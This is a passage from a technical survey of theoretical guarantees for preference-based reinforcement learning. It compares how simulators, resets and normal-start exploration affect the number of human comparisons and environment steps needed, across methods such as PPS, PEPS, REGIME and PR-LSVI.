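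Restarting also made training faster. Liu and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on SPROUT's branched attempts and compared it with one trained only on attempts from scratch. The first scored 7 to 25 points higher on three benchmarks, and each training step took 2.3 hours instead of 3.8. These gains include the benefit of the suggested actions.

Some methods find shared starting states without restoring anything. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) searches recorded runs for a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, then locates the point where they diverge. This produced just 161 pairs. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) takes a state from an expert's recorded run, samples one action from the model being trained and prefers the expert's action. It never executes the sampled action, so it can use states that cannot be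 restored, but whether that action would have worked remains unknown.

### What resets provably gain when rewards are visible

*The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* also proves that resets help agents that observe the reward of every step. The proof concerns value functions, which predict how much reward will follow an action. In a correct value function, the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it can lead to.

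Testing this is difficult when outcomes are random. Suppose the corridor robot gets onto the rug 90% of the time when it drives right from cell 6. Reaching the rug is worth 1 and failing is worth 0, so the correct value is 0.9, but a single attempt gives either 1 or 0. Even the correct value therefore has an average squared error of 0.09. If the learner restores the state 100 times and averages the outcomes, this error falls to 0.0009, and a wrong value is easier to detect.

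An algorithm called SimGolf uses repeated restarts in this way to rule out inconsistent value functions. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples it needs is at most proportional to

H⁵ × C² × log(|Q| / δ) / ε⁴

where |Q| is the number of candidate value functions and C is small if a single distribution of states and actions can cover everything that any policy might do. Halving the acceptable gap ε makes the bound 16 times larger. The guarantee requires only that the correct value function is among the candidates, while earlier guarantees for the same setting without resets needed stronger assumptions. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* conjectures that no algorithm without resets can match this, but does not prove it.

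SimGolf is too slow to run in practice, so the same paper gives a faster algorithm that needs stronger assumptions. Both algorithms observe the reward directly after each restart. A learner that has only comparisons would first have to estimate those rewards from people's answers, and the bound does not count those answers.

The benefit also depends on learning values. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* considers a learner that has a list of candidate policies but no candidate value functions. For this learner, returning to visited states does not guarantee efficient learning, even if the best policy is on the list. Restarting from a fixed distribution that covers the state space well does not guarantee it either when the best policy may be missing from the list. A learner with both kinds of restart can learn efficiently in environments where a small number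 of hidden states generate all the observations, provided the fixed distribution covers the state space well enough.

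## Sample-efficiency guarantees with and without a simulator

Resets provably help a learner that observes every reward, but those proofs do not cover how many human answers a learner needs. Xu and colleagues count answers and steps separately, and analyse one method that has a resettable simulator and another that starts every episode from the same state. Both methods rely on the same main assumption, so comparing their bounds gives a rough idea of how much less efficient learning is without a simulator.

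The analysis covers environments small enough to list every state and action, with S states, A actions per state and H steps per episode. The step number is part of the state, so a robot in cell 6 is in a different state at step 2 than at step 4. Every policy's expected total reward is at most 1. As before, the learner must find a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. The formulas below omit constant and logarithmic factors.

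### Dueling bandits

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses between options whose payoffs it does not know. In a dueling bandit problem, it picks two options each time and finds out only which one won. An algorithm for this problem decides which pair to try next and when to stop.

With K options, the algorithm OPT-Maximize needs about K / g² comparisons to find one that no rival beats more than 50% + g of the time. The g is squared because each answer is noisy. Telling a coin that lands heads 60% of the time from a fair one takes roughly 100 tosses, but a 51% coin takes roughly 10,000. OPT-Maximize needs a value for g before it starts, but another algorithm, Beat-the-Mean, can work with any number of comparisons.

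Xu and colleagues run a dueling bandit in every state, with the available actions as its options.

### Working backwards with a simulator

Their simulator method is called Preference-based Policy Search (PPS). It starts with the last step of the episode:

1. Put the agent in one of the states that can occur at this step.
2. Get two actions from that state's bandit. Run each one from the state, followed by the best policy found so far for the later steps.
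3. Ask a person which run is better and pass the answer to the bandit.
4. When the bandit finishes, make its winner the policy's action in that state.
5. After doing this for every state at this step, move one step earlier.

Suppose the corridor robot has five-step episodes. PPS first chooses the robot's action in each cell for step 5, then for step 4, and works backwards to step 1. When it compares "right" with "stay" in cell 6 on step 2, it has already chosen the actions for the later steps, so the comparison tests only the step 2 action. Every query is a common-start query, because the simulator returns the robot to the same state for the second run.

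If each chosen action loses at most ε / H, the whole episode loses at most ε. Each bandit therefore needs an accuracy of about ε / H, which takes H²A / ε² comparisons. For S states, the total is H²SA / ε² comparisons. Each comparison needs two runs of at most H steps, so the number of steps is H times larger, H³SA / ε².

### What the answers have to satisfy

The guarantee assumes that a better policy wins more often. For any two policies run from the same state, some constant C₀ above zero must satisfy

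P(a run of policy 1 beats a run of policy 2) − ½ ≥ C₀ × (value of policy 1 − value of policy 2)

whenever policy 1 has the higher value. This is a stronger condition than it looks, because a person compares individual runs while the learner wants the best average.

Xu and colleagues show what can go wrong even if the person always picks the run with more reward. Suppose there are three policies:

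- Policy X earns 1 point 20% of the time and 0.01 otherwise, for an average of 0.208.
- Policy Y always earns 0.02.
- Policy Z earns 0.5 points 60% of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.3.

Policy Y beats X 80% of the time, Z beats Y 60% of the time, and X beats Z 52% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, so they do not identify a best policy, even though Z has the highest average.

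Noisy answers do not always solve this. Suppose the owner wants the rug vacuumed and follows the Bradley-Terry rule. One policy spends four steps on the rug 30% of the time and never reaches it otherwise, while another always spends one step on it. The first averages more points, 1.2 against 1, but the owner prefers its run only 47% of the time. The assumption does hold if the owner's probability of choosing a run rises linearly with the difference in reward. It also holds for the Bradley-Terry rule if nothing in the environment is random, since each policy then produces only one run.

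OPT-Maximize also needs strong stochastic transitivity. If policy 1 is better than policy 2, which is better than policy 3, then policy 1 must beat policy 3 at least as reliably as it beats policy 2 and at least as reliably as policy 2 beats policy 3.

### Reaching the same state twice

Without a simulator, the agent has to travel to a state before it can compare actions there. Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search (PEPS) also works backwards and uses a dueling bandit in each state, but the agent must also learn how to reach each state. For each target state, PEPS gives the agent an artificial reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. It then uses EULER, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to learn to collect this reward without any human answers.

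When the agent reaches the target state, it takes the first of the two actions that the bandit algorithm has chosen to compare, then follows the current policy to the end of the episode. PEPS stores this run. The next time the agent reaches the same state, it takes the other action, and a person compares the two runs. Each comparison therefore requires two episodes that reach the target state, and episodes that miss it provide no comparison.

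Some states may be almost impossible to reach. PEPS can ignore a state if every policy reaches it with probability below ε / (2S), because mistakes in all such states together reduce expected reward by at most ε / 2. With 20 states and an ε of 0.1, the cutoff is one episode in 400. A single comparison at a state just above the cutoff may take 800 episodes, whereas a simulator needs two short runs.

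This explains most of the bound on steps. Each state needs H²A / ε² comparisons, and collecting them can take up to about S / ε times as many episodes when the agent rarely reaches that state. With S states and H steps per episode, the total is H³S²A / ε³ steps. Learning to navigate adds S⁴AH³ / ε steps. The number of comparisons is the same as with a simulator, because the agent requests no comparison when it fails to reach the state.

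Xu and colleagues also analyse a version of PEPS that gives every state the same number of episodes and uses all the resulting visits, instead of setting a target accuracy for each bandit. If the agent reaches one state 100 times as often as another, the accuracy there is about 10 times finer, which makes sense because mistakes there matter more often. This version uses steps more efficiently but needs more comparison queries. It also requires the further assumption that one policy's advantage over another is never more than the sum of the advantages along the way.

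### The bounds in numbers

The table gives the bounds for 20 states, two actions, five steps and an ε of 0.1. "Answer-saving" PEPS sets a target accuracy for each bandit, and "step-saving" PEPS does not.

| Method | Comparisons | Steps | Comparisons in the example | Steps in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPS, with a simulator | H²SA / ε² | H³SA / ε² | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Answer-saving PEPS | H²SA / ε² | H³S²A / ε³ + S⁴AH³ / ε | 100,000 | 500 million |
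| Step-saving PEPS | HS²A / ε² | H²S²A / ε² + S⁴AH³ / ε | 400,000 | 402 million |

Without a simulator, the bound allows 1,000 times as many steps but the same number of answers. Christiano and colleagues measured 3 to 5 seconds per answer, and at that rate 100,000 answers would take 83 to 139 hours.

Step-saving PEPS is hard to justify here, because it uses four times as many answers to save about 20% of the steps. Both versions use 400 million steps to learn to navigate. Step-saving PEPS saves a much larger share of the steps when the learner needs higher accuracy. With an ε of 0.01, its bound is 4.2 billion steps and 40 million answers, compared with 104 billion steps and 10 million answers for answer-saving PEPS.

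These figures are useful for comparing how sample requirements grow, but not for predicting how many samples an actual run would need. With δ at 5%, including the omitted logarithms would multiply the PPS figures by about 6 and the navigation term by about 1,200. The figures also omit constants, including C₀, which depends on how reliably people notice small differences.

In practice, an agent can learn something useful in far fewer steps. Xu and colleagues tested a simplified PEPS that replaced EULER with ordinary Q-learning and used every episode, whichever state the agent had reached. In random environments with 20 states and five steps, it beat two earlier methods by more than two standard deviations, using at most 160 episodes. In a small grid with nearly error-free answers, it almost always found the best policy. They tuned its settings but left the other methods at their defaults,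 so the comparison somewhat favours PEPS.

### How much of the gap is necessary

The bounds above are upper bounds on the number of steps a particular method needs. A better method could need far fewer, or a better proof could show that the same method does. A lower bound is a number of steps below which no method can succeed in every environment of a given size.

Xu and colleagues use results from ordinary reinforcement learning to derive lower bounds of SA / ε² comparisons and HSA / ε² steps, which are 4,000 comparisons and 20,000 steps in the example. The comparison bounds for PPS and answer-saving PEPS are within a factor of H², or 25, of the lower bound. The step bound for answer-saving PEPS is 25,000 times the lower bound.

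The lower bound of 20,000 steps without a simulator is below PPS's upper bound of 500,000 with one, so some method without a simulator may need no more steps than PPS. These results therefore do not show that a simulator reduces the number of steps by a factor of 1,000, or even by a factor of 2.

A result for visible rewards also suggests that much of the gap could disappear. Xu and colleagues cite an upper bound of H³SA / ε² steps for agents that see every reward and have no simulator. In the example, this is 500,000 steps, the same as for PPS, so exploration alone need not make the bound 1,000 times larger. Hidden rewards may make exploration harder, but PEPS also uses many episodes to travel to one state at a time, and a method that learns about several states on each trip might avoid many of these episodes.

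Saving visited states should also help. In the worst case described above, the robot needs about 400 episodes, or 2,000 steps, to reach a rare state once it has learned the way. If it could save that state, it would have to reach it only once. Reaching 20 such states would then take 40,000 steps, compared with the 100 million that the answer-saving bound allows for repeated visits. The robot would still have to learn the way, so this rough calculation is not a guarantee for partial resets.

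### Counting mistakes during learning

PPS and PEPS are judged only by the final policy. If the agent is already doing useful work while it learns, a designer may care about its mistakes along the way. Regret, in this context, is the total shortfall of all the policies the agent has run so far, compared with the best policy. (Knox and colleagues use the same word for the shortfall of a single segment.)

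Regret bounds usually grow with √T, where T is the number of rounds. The bound on the average shortfall per round then falls as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. A policy picked uniformly at random from the past rounds has an expected shortfall equal to that average.

In 2019, Novoseller, Sui and colleagues introduced Dueling Posterior Sampling, an early method with a regret guarantee. It maintains probability distributions over rewards and transitions and samples from them to choose the policies it runs. A person then compares the results. The method needs no simulator. According to Xu and colleagues, its guarantee applies only in the limit, and the number of rounds before the estimates become reliable could grow exponentially with H. They also say the computation is practical only for environments with a few states.

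*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) gives bounds that hold after any number of rounds. In each round, the learner runs two policies and gets one comparison. The person chooses between the two trajectories according to the logistic rule, and a trajectory's score is a weighted sum of d known features. These features can describe the whole trajectory and need not be sums over steps. For example, a feature could record whether the robot visited the rug before the desk. The best action may therefore depend on everything the robot has done so far.

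The regret bounds are:

- With known transition probabilities: SHd × √T
- With unknown transition probabilities: (√d + H² + S) × √(dT) + √(SAHT)

For the earlier example with two features, these bounds are about 200√T and 80√T. The learner that knows more has the larger bound, but it could ignore its extra knowledge and do as well as the other learner, so its bound must be loose. This is another reason not to treat the difference between two upper bounds as the value of better access.

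### Replacing states with features

A bound that grows with S, the number of states, is of little use for a robot that sees through a camera, because there are too many possible images to list. In *Human-in-the-loop*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) replace S with a measure of how hard the environment and the person's preferences are to learn.

The measure, called the Eluder dimension, is roughly the length of the longest series of questions in which each answer could still surprise a learner that knew all the previous answers. For preferences that depend on a weighted sum of d features, it is about d, regardless of the number of states.

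Their method, Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP), repeats these steps:

1. Fit one function to the observed transitions and another to the answers.
2. Collect all the alternatives that also fit the data reasonably well.
3. Keep every policy that might still be the best under some of those alternatives.
4. Among these, run the two policies whose comparison is most uncertain, and ask a person about the result.

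The third step limits regret because the agent stops running clearly worse policies. The fourth makes the agent explore. PbOP needs no simulator, but the designer must provide families of functions that contain the true transitions and preferences. PbOP also assumes that some policy wins at least half the time against every other policy. Chen and colleagues measure regret in winning probability instead of reward points.

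When the transitions and preferences both depend on weighted sums of features, PbOP's bound nearly matches a lower bound. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their transition terms differ by a factor of √H. Chen and colleagues say that PbOP is computationally inefficient, so its bound mainly shows what a learner with unlimited computation could do.

The same runs can also yield more answers if people compare each run with every other. Ten runs then give the learner 45 answers, whereas five separate pairs give only five. For the same number of runs, comparing n at a time reduces the preference part of the bound by a factor of √n but does not improve the transition part. This makes sense when running the robot is expensive and labelling is cheap.

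### Exploring before asking anyone

In PbOP and Dueling RL, a person must compare every pair of runs as it is produced, even when the learner mainly needs to find out how the environment works. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) separates learning the environment from asking for comparisons. Its method, REGIME, learns the transitions first, then collects pairs of trajectories, and only then asks for all the comparisons at once.

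REGIME chooses pairs that differ in ways the earlier pairs did not. Suppose four pairs have each differed by 2 on the rug feature and not at all on the desk feature. REGIME adds a starting constant to the sum of the squared earlier differences on each feature, then divides the next pair's difference on that feature by the square root of the total. If the constant is 1, another rug pair with a difference of 2 scores 2 / √17, or 0.49. A desk pair with a difference of 1 scores 1, so REGIME chooses the desk pair.

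Zhan and colleagues compare their method with Dueling RL for environments with a finite list of states. They leave out factors that depend on H and on the sizes of the features and weights:

- Dueling RL needs (S²Ad + κ²d²) / ε² trajectory pairs and the same number of answers.
- REGIME needs (S²Ad + κ²d²) / ε² trajectory pairs but only κ²d² / ε² answers.

As before, κ is large when some answers are almost certain. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, κ is about 5.1. In the example with 20 states and two features, both methods need about 170,000 pairs, but REGIME needs human answers for only 10,000 of them. Doubling the number of states would not change the number of answers. However, the full theorem for REGIME also contains a factor of H⁵, which is 3,125 for a five-step episode, so the 10,000 is not comparable with PPS's 100,000.

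REGIME needs fewer human comparisons because it doesn't ask people about trajectories it collects only to learn how the environment works. It requires no simulator, since it always starts from the environment's normal start states. The designer must know the features in advance, and the reward must be a weighted sum of them. Under these conditions, the same trajectories can be used for several users who want different things.

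Christiano and colleagues got strange behaviour in Pong when they asked all their comparison queries at the start, but the clips in those queries came from an untrained agent. REGIME instead first learns how to reach different parts of the environment and then deliberately varies the features. Even so, it cannot use early answers to drop queries that no longer matter.

Zhan and colleagues also consider asking a person to compare two actions in a single state, assuming the agent behaves optimally afterwards. The robot could stop in cell 6 and ask whether it should go right or stay. It would need to reach the state only once, whereas PEPS must reach it twice. However, the person must correctly anticipate what happens next.

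This kind of question can also require far fewer answers, because the relevant κ depends on how much a single action can matter instead of how much two whole trajectories can differ. If total rewards can differ by up to 5 points, κ is about 150. If the best and worst actions in a state never differ by more than 1 point, κ is about 5.1. The bounds contain κ², so this change alone reduces them by a factor of almost 900.

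### Methods that a computer can run

REGIME has to search all policies for the pair whose expected features differ most in ways not yet covered. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, point out that nobody knows how to do this search with standard planning methods. They consider PbOP and Dueling RL intractable even for environments with few states, partly because the number of policies to track can grow exponentially.

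Their own method, PR-LSVI, avoids these searches by adding random noise:

1. Fit the reward weights to the answers so far, then add noise that is larger where the data say less.
2. Estimate the value of each action in the same way, again with noise.
3. Run the policy that looks best under these noisy estimates, and run the previous round's policy for comparison.
4. Ask a person only if the learner is unsure enough about how the two trajectories compare.

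The noise makes the robot explore, because an uncertain rug weight will sometimes come out high enough to make the rug look attractive. Once the noisy weights are fixed, finding the best policy is an ordinary planning problem. The running time grows polynomially with the problem's size if people follow the Bradley-Terry rule.

PR-LSVI decides whether to request a comparison by drawing two sets of reward weights and measuring how far apart their predicted differences in reward are on average. This disagreement is always 0 for two identical trajectories. If the learner's uncertainty about the rug weight has a standard deviation of 1, the average disagreement is 2.3 points for the rug pair, whose segments differ by two steps on the rug. When the standard deviation has fallen to 0.1, the disagreement is 0.23. With a threshold of 0.5, the learner would request a comparison only in the first case.

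The rule can still select queries with a predictable answer. Suppose one set of weights scores a trajectory 3 points above the alternative, and the other set scores it 7 points above. They differ by 4 points, but the probability that the person chooses that trajectory is 95% under the first set and 99.9% under the second, so the pair would have almost no information gain.

Wu and Sun prove that PR-LSVI achieves a nearly optimal trade-off between regret and the number of comparison queries. It needs no simulator, but it requires a linear MDP, an environment in which the same known features determine both the rewards and the transition probabilities. Few real tasks meet this requirement exactly. For other environments, they propose a similar method that samples whole models of the rewards and transitions. This method is practical only if a designer can compute or approximate the probability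 distributions it samples from.

The choice to compare the latest policy with an older one could also be useful in practice. Two runs of the same policy become more alike as the policy converges, so queries that pair it with an older policy stay informative for longer.

### Learning from comparisons that already exist

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses a learner that cannot act or choose questions and has only a fixed set of n answered comparisons. The reward is again a weighted sum of d known features.

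If the recordings cover the right behaviour, a pessimistic learner, which rates rarely recorded actions below their estimated reward, can find a policy whose shortfall is proportional to √((d + log(1/δ)) / n). Zhu and colleagues construct problems in which a learner that just maximises its best-fitting reward stays at least 0.1 below the best policy on average, no matter how many answers it has. A few lucky comparisons can give a rare action a high estimated reward, and the learner then chooses that action every time.

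Coverage therefore serves the same purpose as exploration does in PEPS. Pace and colleagues' bounds for Sim-OPRL have a similar requirement, although that method can use a learned model to choose new comparisons.

### When greedy questions are nearly optimal

None of these guarantees covers the simplest approach, which is to always ask the question with the highest information gain. A different kind of guarantee covers it, but only relative to other learners that choose from the same set of questions.

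Suppose a learner with a simulator can choose questions from a fixed set of pairs, and the person's mistakes are independent. The expected information from those questions, calculated before any are answered, then has diminishing returns. A question never adds more to a list than it would to a shorter list contained in it. This is why asking about the rug pair twice provides less than twice as much expected information as asking once.

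Let F be the most information that any T questions from the set can provide. At any point, adding the whole best list would bring the greedy learner to at least F. Because of diminishing returns, at least one question on that list would close at least 1/T of the remaining gap to F, and the greedy choice closes at least as much. After T questions, the gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/T)^T of F. With ten questions, this is 35%, so the greedy list provides at least 65% of the best possible information. For longer lists, the guarantee falls toward 63%.

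This argument applies to lists chosen in advance, such as a batch. It no longer holds if the learner sees each answer before choosing the next question, because a surprising answer can make a question more valuable after it has been asked. Suppose the learner is 98% sure that the owner wants the rug vacuumed. The rug pair is then worth 0.04 bits. If the owner picks the other segment, the learner's confidence falls to 87%, and asking again is worth 0.23 bits.

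Even where the guarantee holds, its value depends on the set of questions. If a designer leaves out every start state beyond cell 3, the greedy learner may get all the information the set can provide and still learn nothing about the rug.

When a learner draws its questions from experience, its behaviour also determines which ones it can ask. Some questions from the best plan may not be available yet, so the greedy learner may be unable to choose one that closes 1/T of the gap. Exploring can also have no immediate value but a lot of value later, which violates diminishing returns.

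Suppose the robot has only brushed the edge of the rug, and asking about the resulting pair once would yield 0.044 bits. In each of ten rounds, it can either ask a question or drive further. A greedy learner would ask about the edge pair ten times and gain less than 0.44 bits. Another learner could spend three rounds driving onto the rug, then ask about the better pair seven times and gain about 0.97 bits. If the edge pair yielded only 0.001 bits, the greedy learner would gain about 1% of what was possible.

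Exploring first restores the guarantee in a limited form. Once REGIME has collected its trajectories, the set of possible queries is fixed, and a greedy learner could choose a nearly optimal batch from it. That batch would be nearly optimal only among those that can be built from the collected trajectories, not among all those a simulator could produce.

Information gain can also be the basis of a guarantee about the final policy. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould et al., 2025) studies a learner that knows the dynamics and can choose any start state, but asks an expert for demonstrations instead of trajectory comparisons. Its method, PAC-EIG, picks the start state from which a demonstration should reveal the most about where the current policy makes serious mistakes, so it avoids asking about parts of the reward that would not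 change what the agent does.

Bajgar and colleagues bound the expected number of demonstrations needed for a reliable policy. They also show that an earlier rule, which selects states only by how unpredictable the expert's actions are, can keep selecting a state where every action is equally good, so that the learner never learns anything. Their proof assumes that the learner can start in any state it chooses, so it does not apply to a robot that has to travel to its start state.

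### Matching access to guarantees

The methods below that use a normal start all begin a new episode after a fixed number of steps, so their guarantees do not apply directly to a robot that runs without resets.

| Access | Method | Main assumptions | What the guarantee covers | Can a computer run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known dynamics, any start state | PAC-EIG | Short list of states; an expert gives demonstrations | Number of demonstrations | Yes, in small environments |
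| Resettable simulator | PPS | Short list of states; better policies win more often | Answers and steps | Yes, in small environments |
| Restarts from visited states | SimGolf | The agent observes rewards | Samples, but not human answers | No |
| Normal start only | PEPS | Same as PPS | Answers and steps, with a much larger bound on steps | Yes, in small environments |
| Normal start only | Dueling Posterior Sampling | Short list of states; choice probabilities linear in reward | Regret, only in the limit | Only with a few states |
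| Normal start only | Dueling RL | Short list of states; known trajectory features | Regret, with one answer per round | No |
| Normal start only | PbOP | Known families of transition and preference functions | Regret, with one answer per round | No |
| Normal start only | REGIME | Reward linear in known features | Answers and trajectories, counted separately | No known efficient search |
| Normal start only | PR-LSVI | Rewards and transitions linear in known features | Regret and answers | Yes, in polynomial time |
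| Recorded transitions, new answers | Sim-OPRL | Recordings cover the best policy's transitions | Final shortfall, given the recordings and answers | Yes, in an approximate form |
| Recorded comparisons only | Pessimistic reward fitting | Reward linear in known features; good coverage | Final shortfall, given the answers | Yes, in an approximate form |
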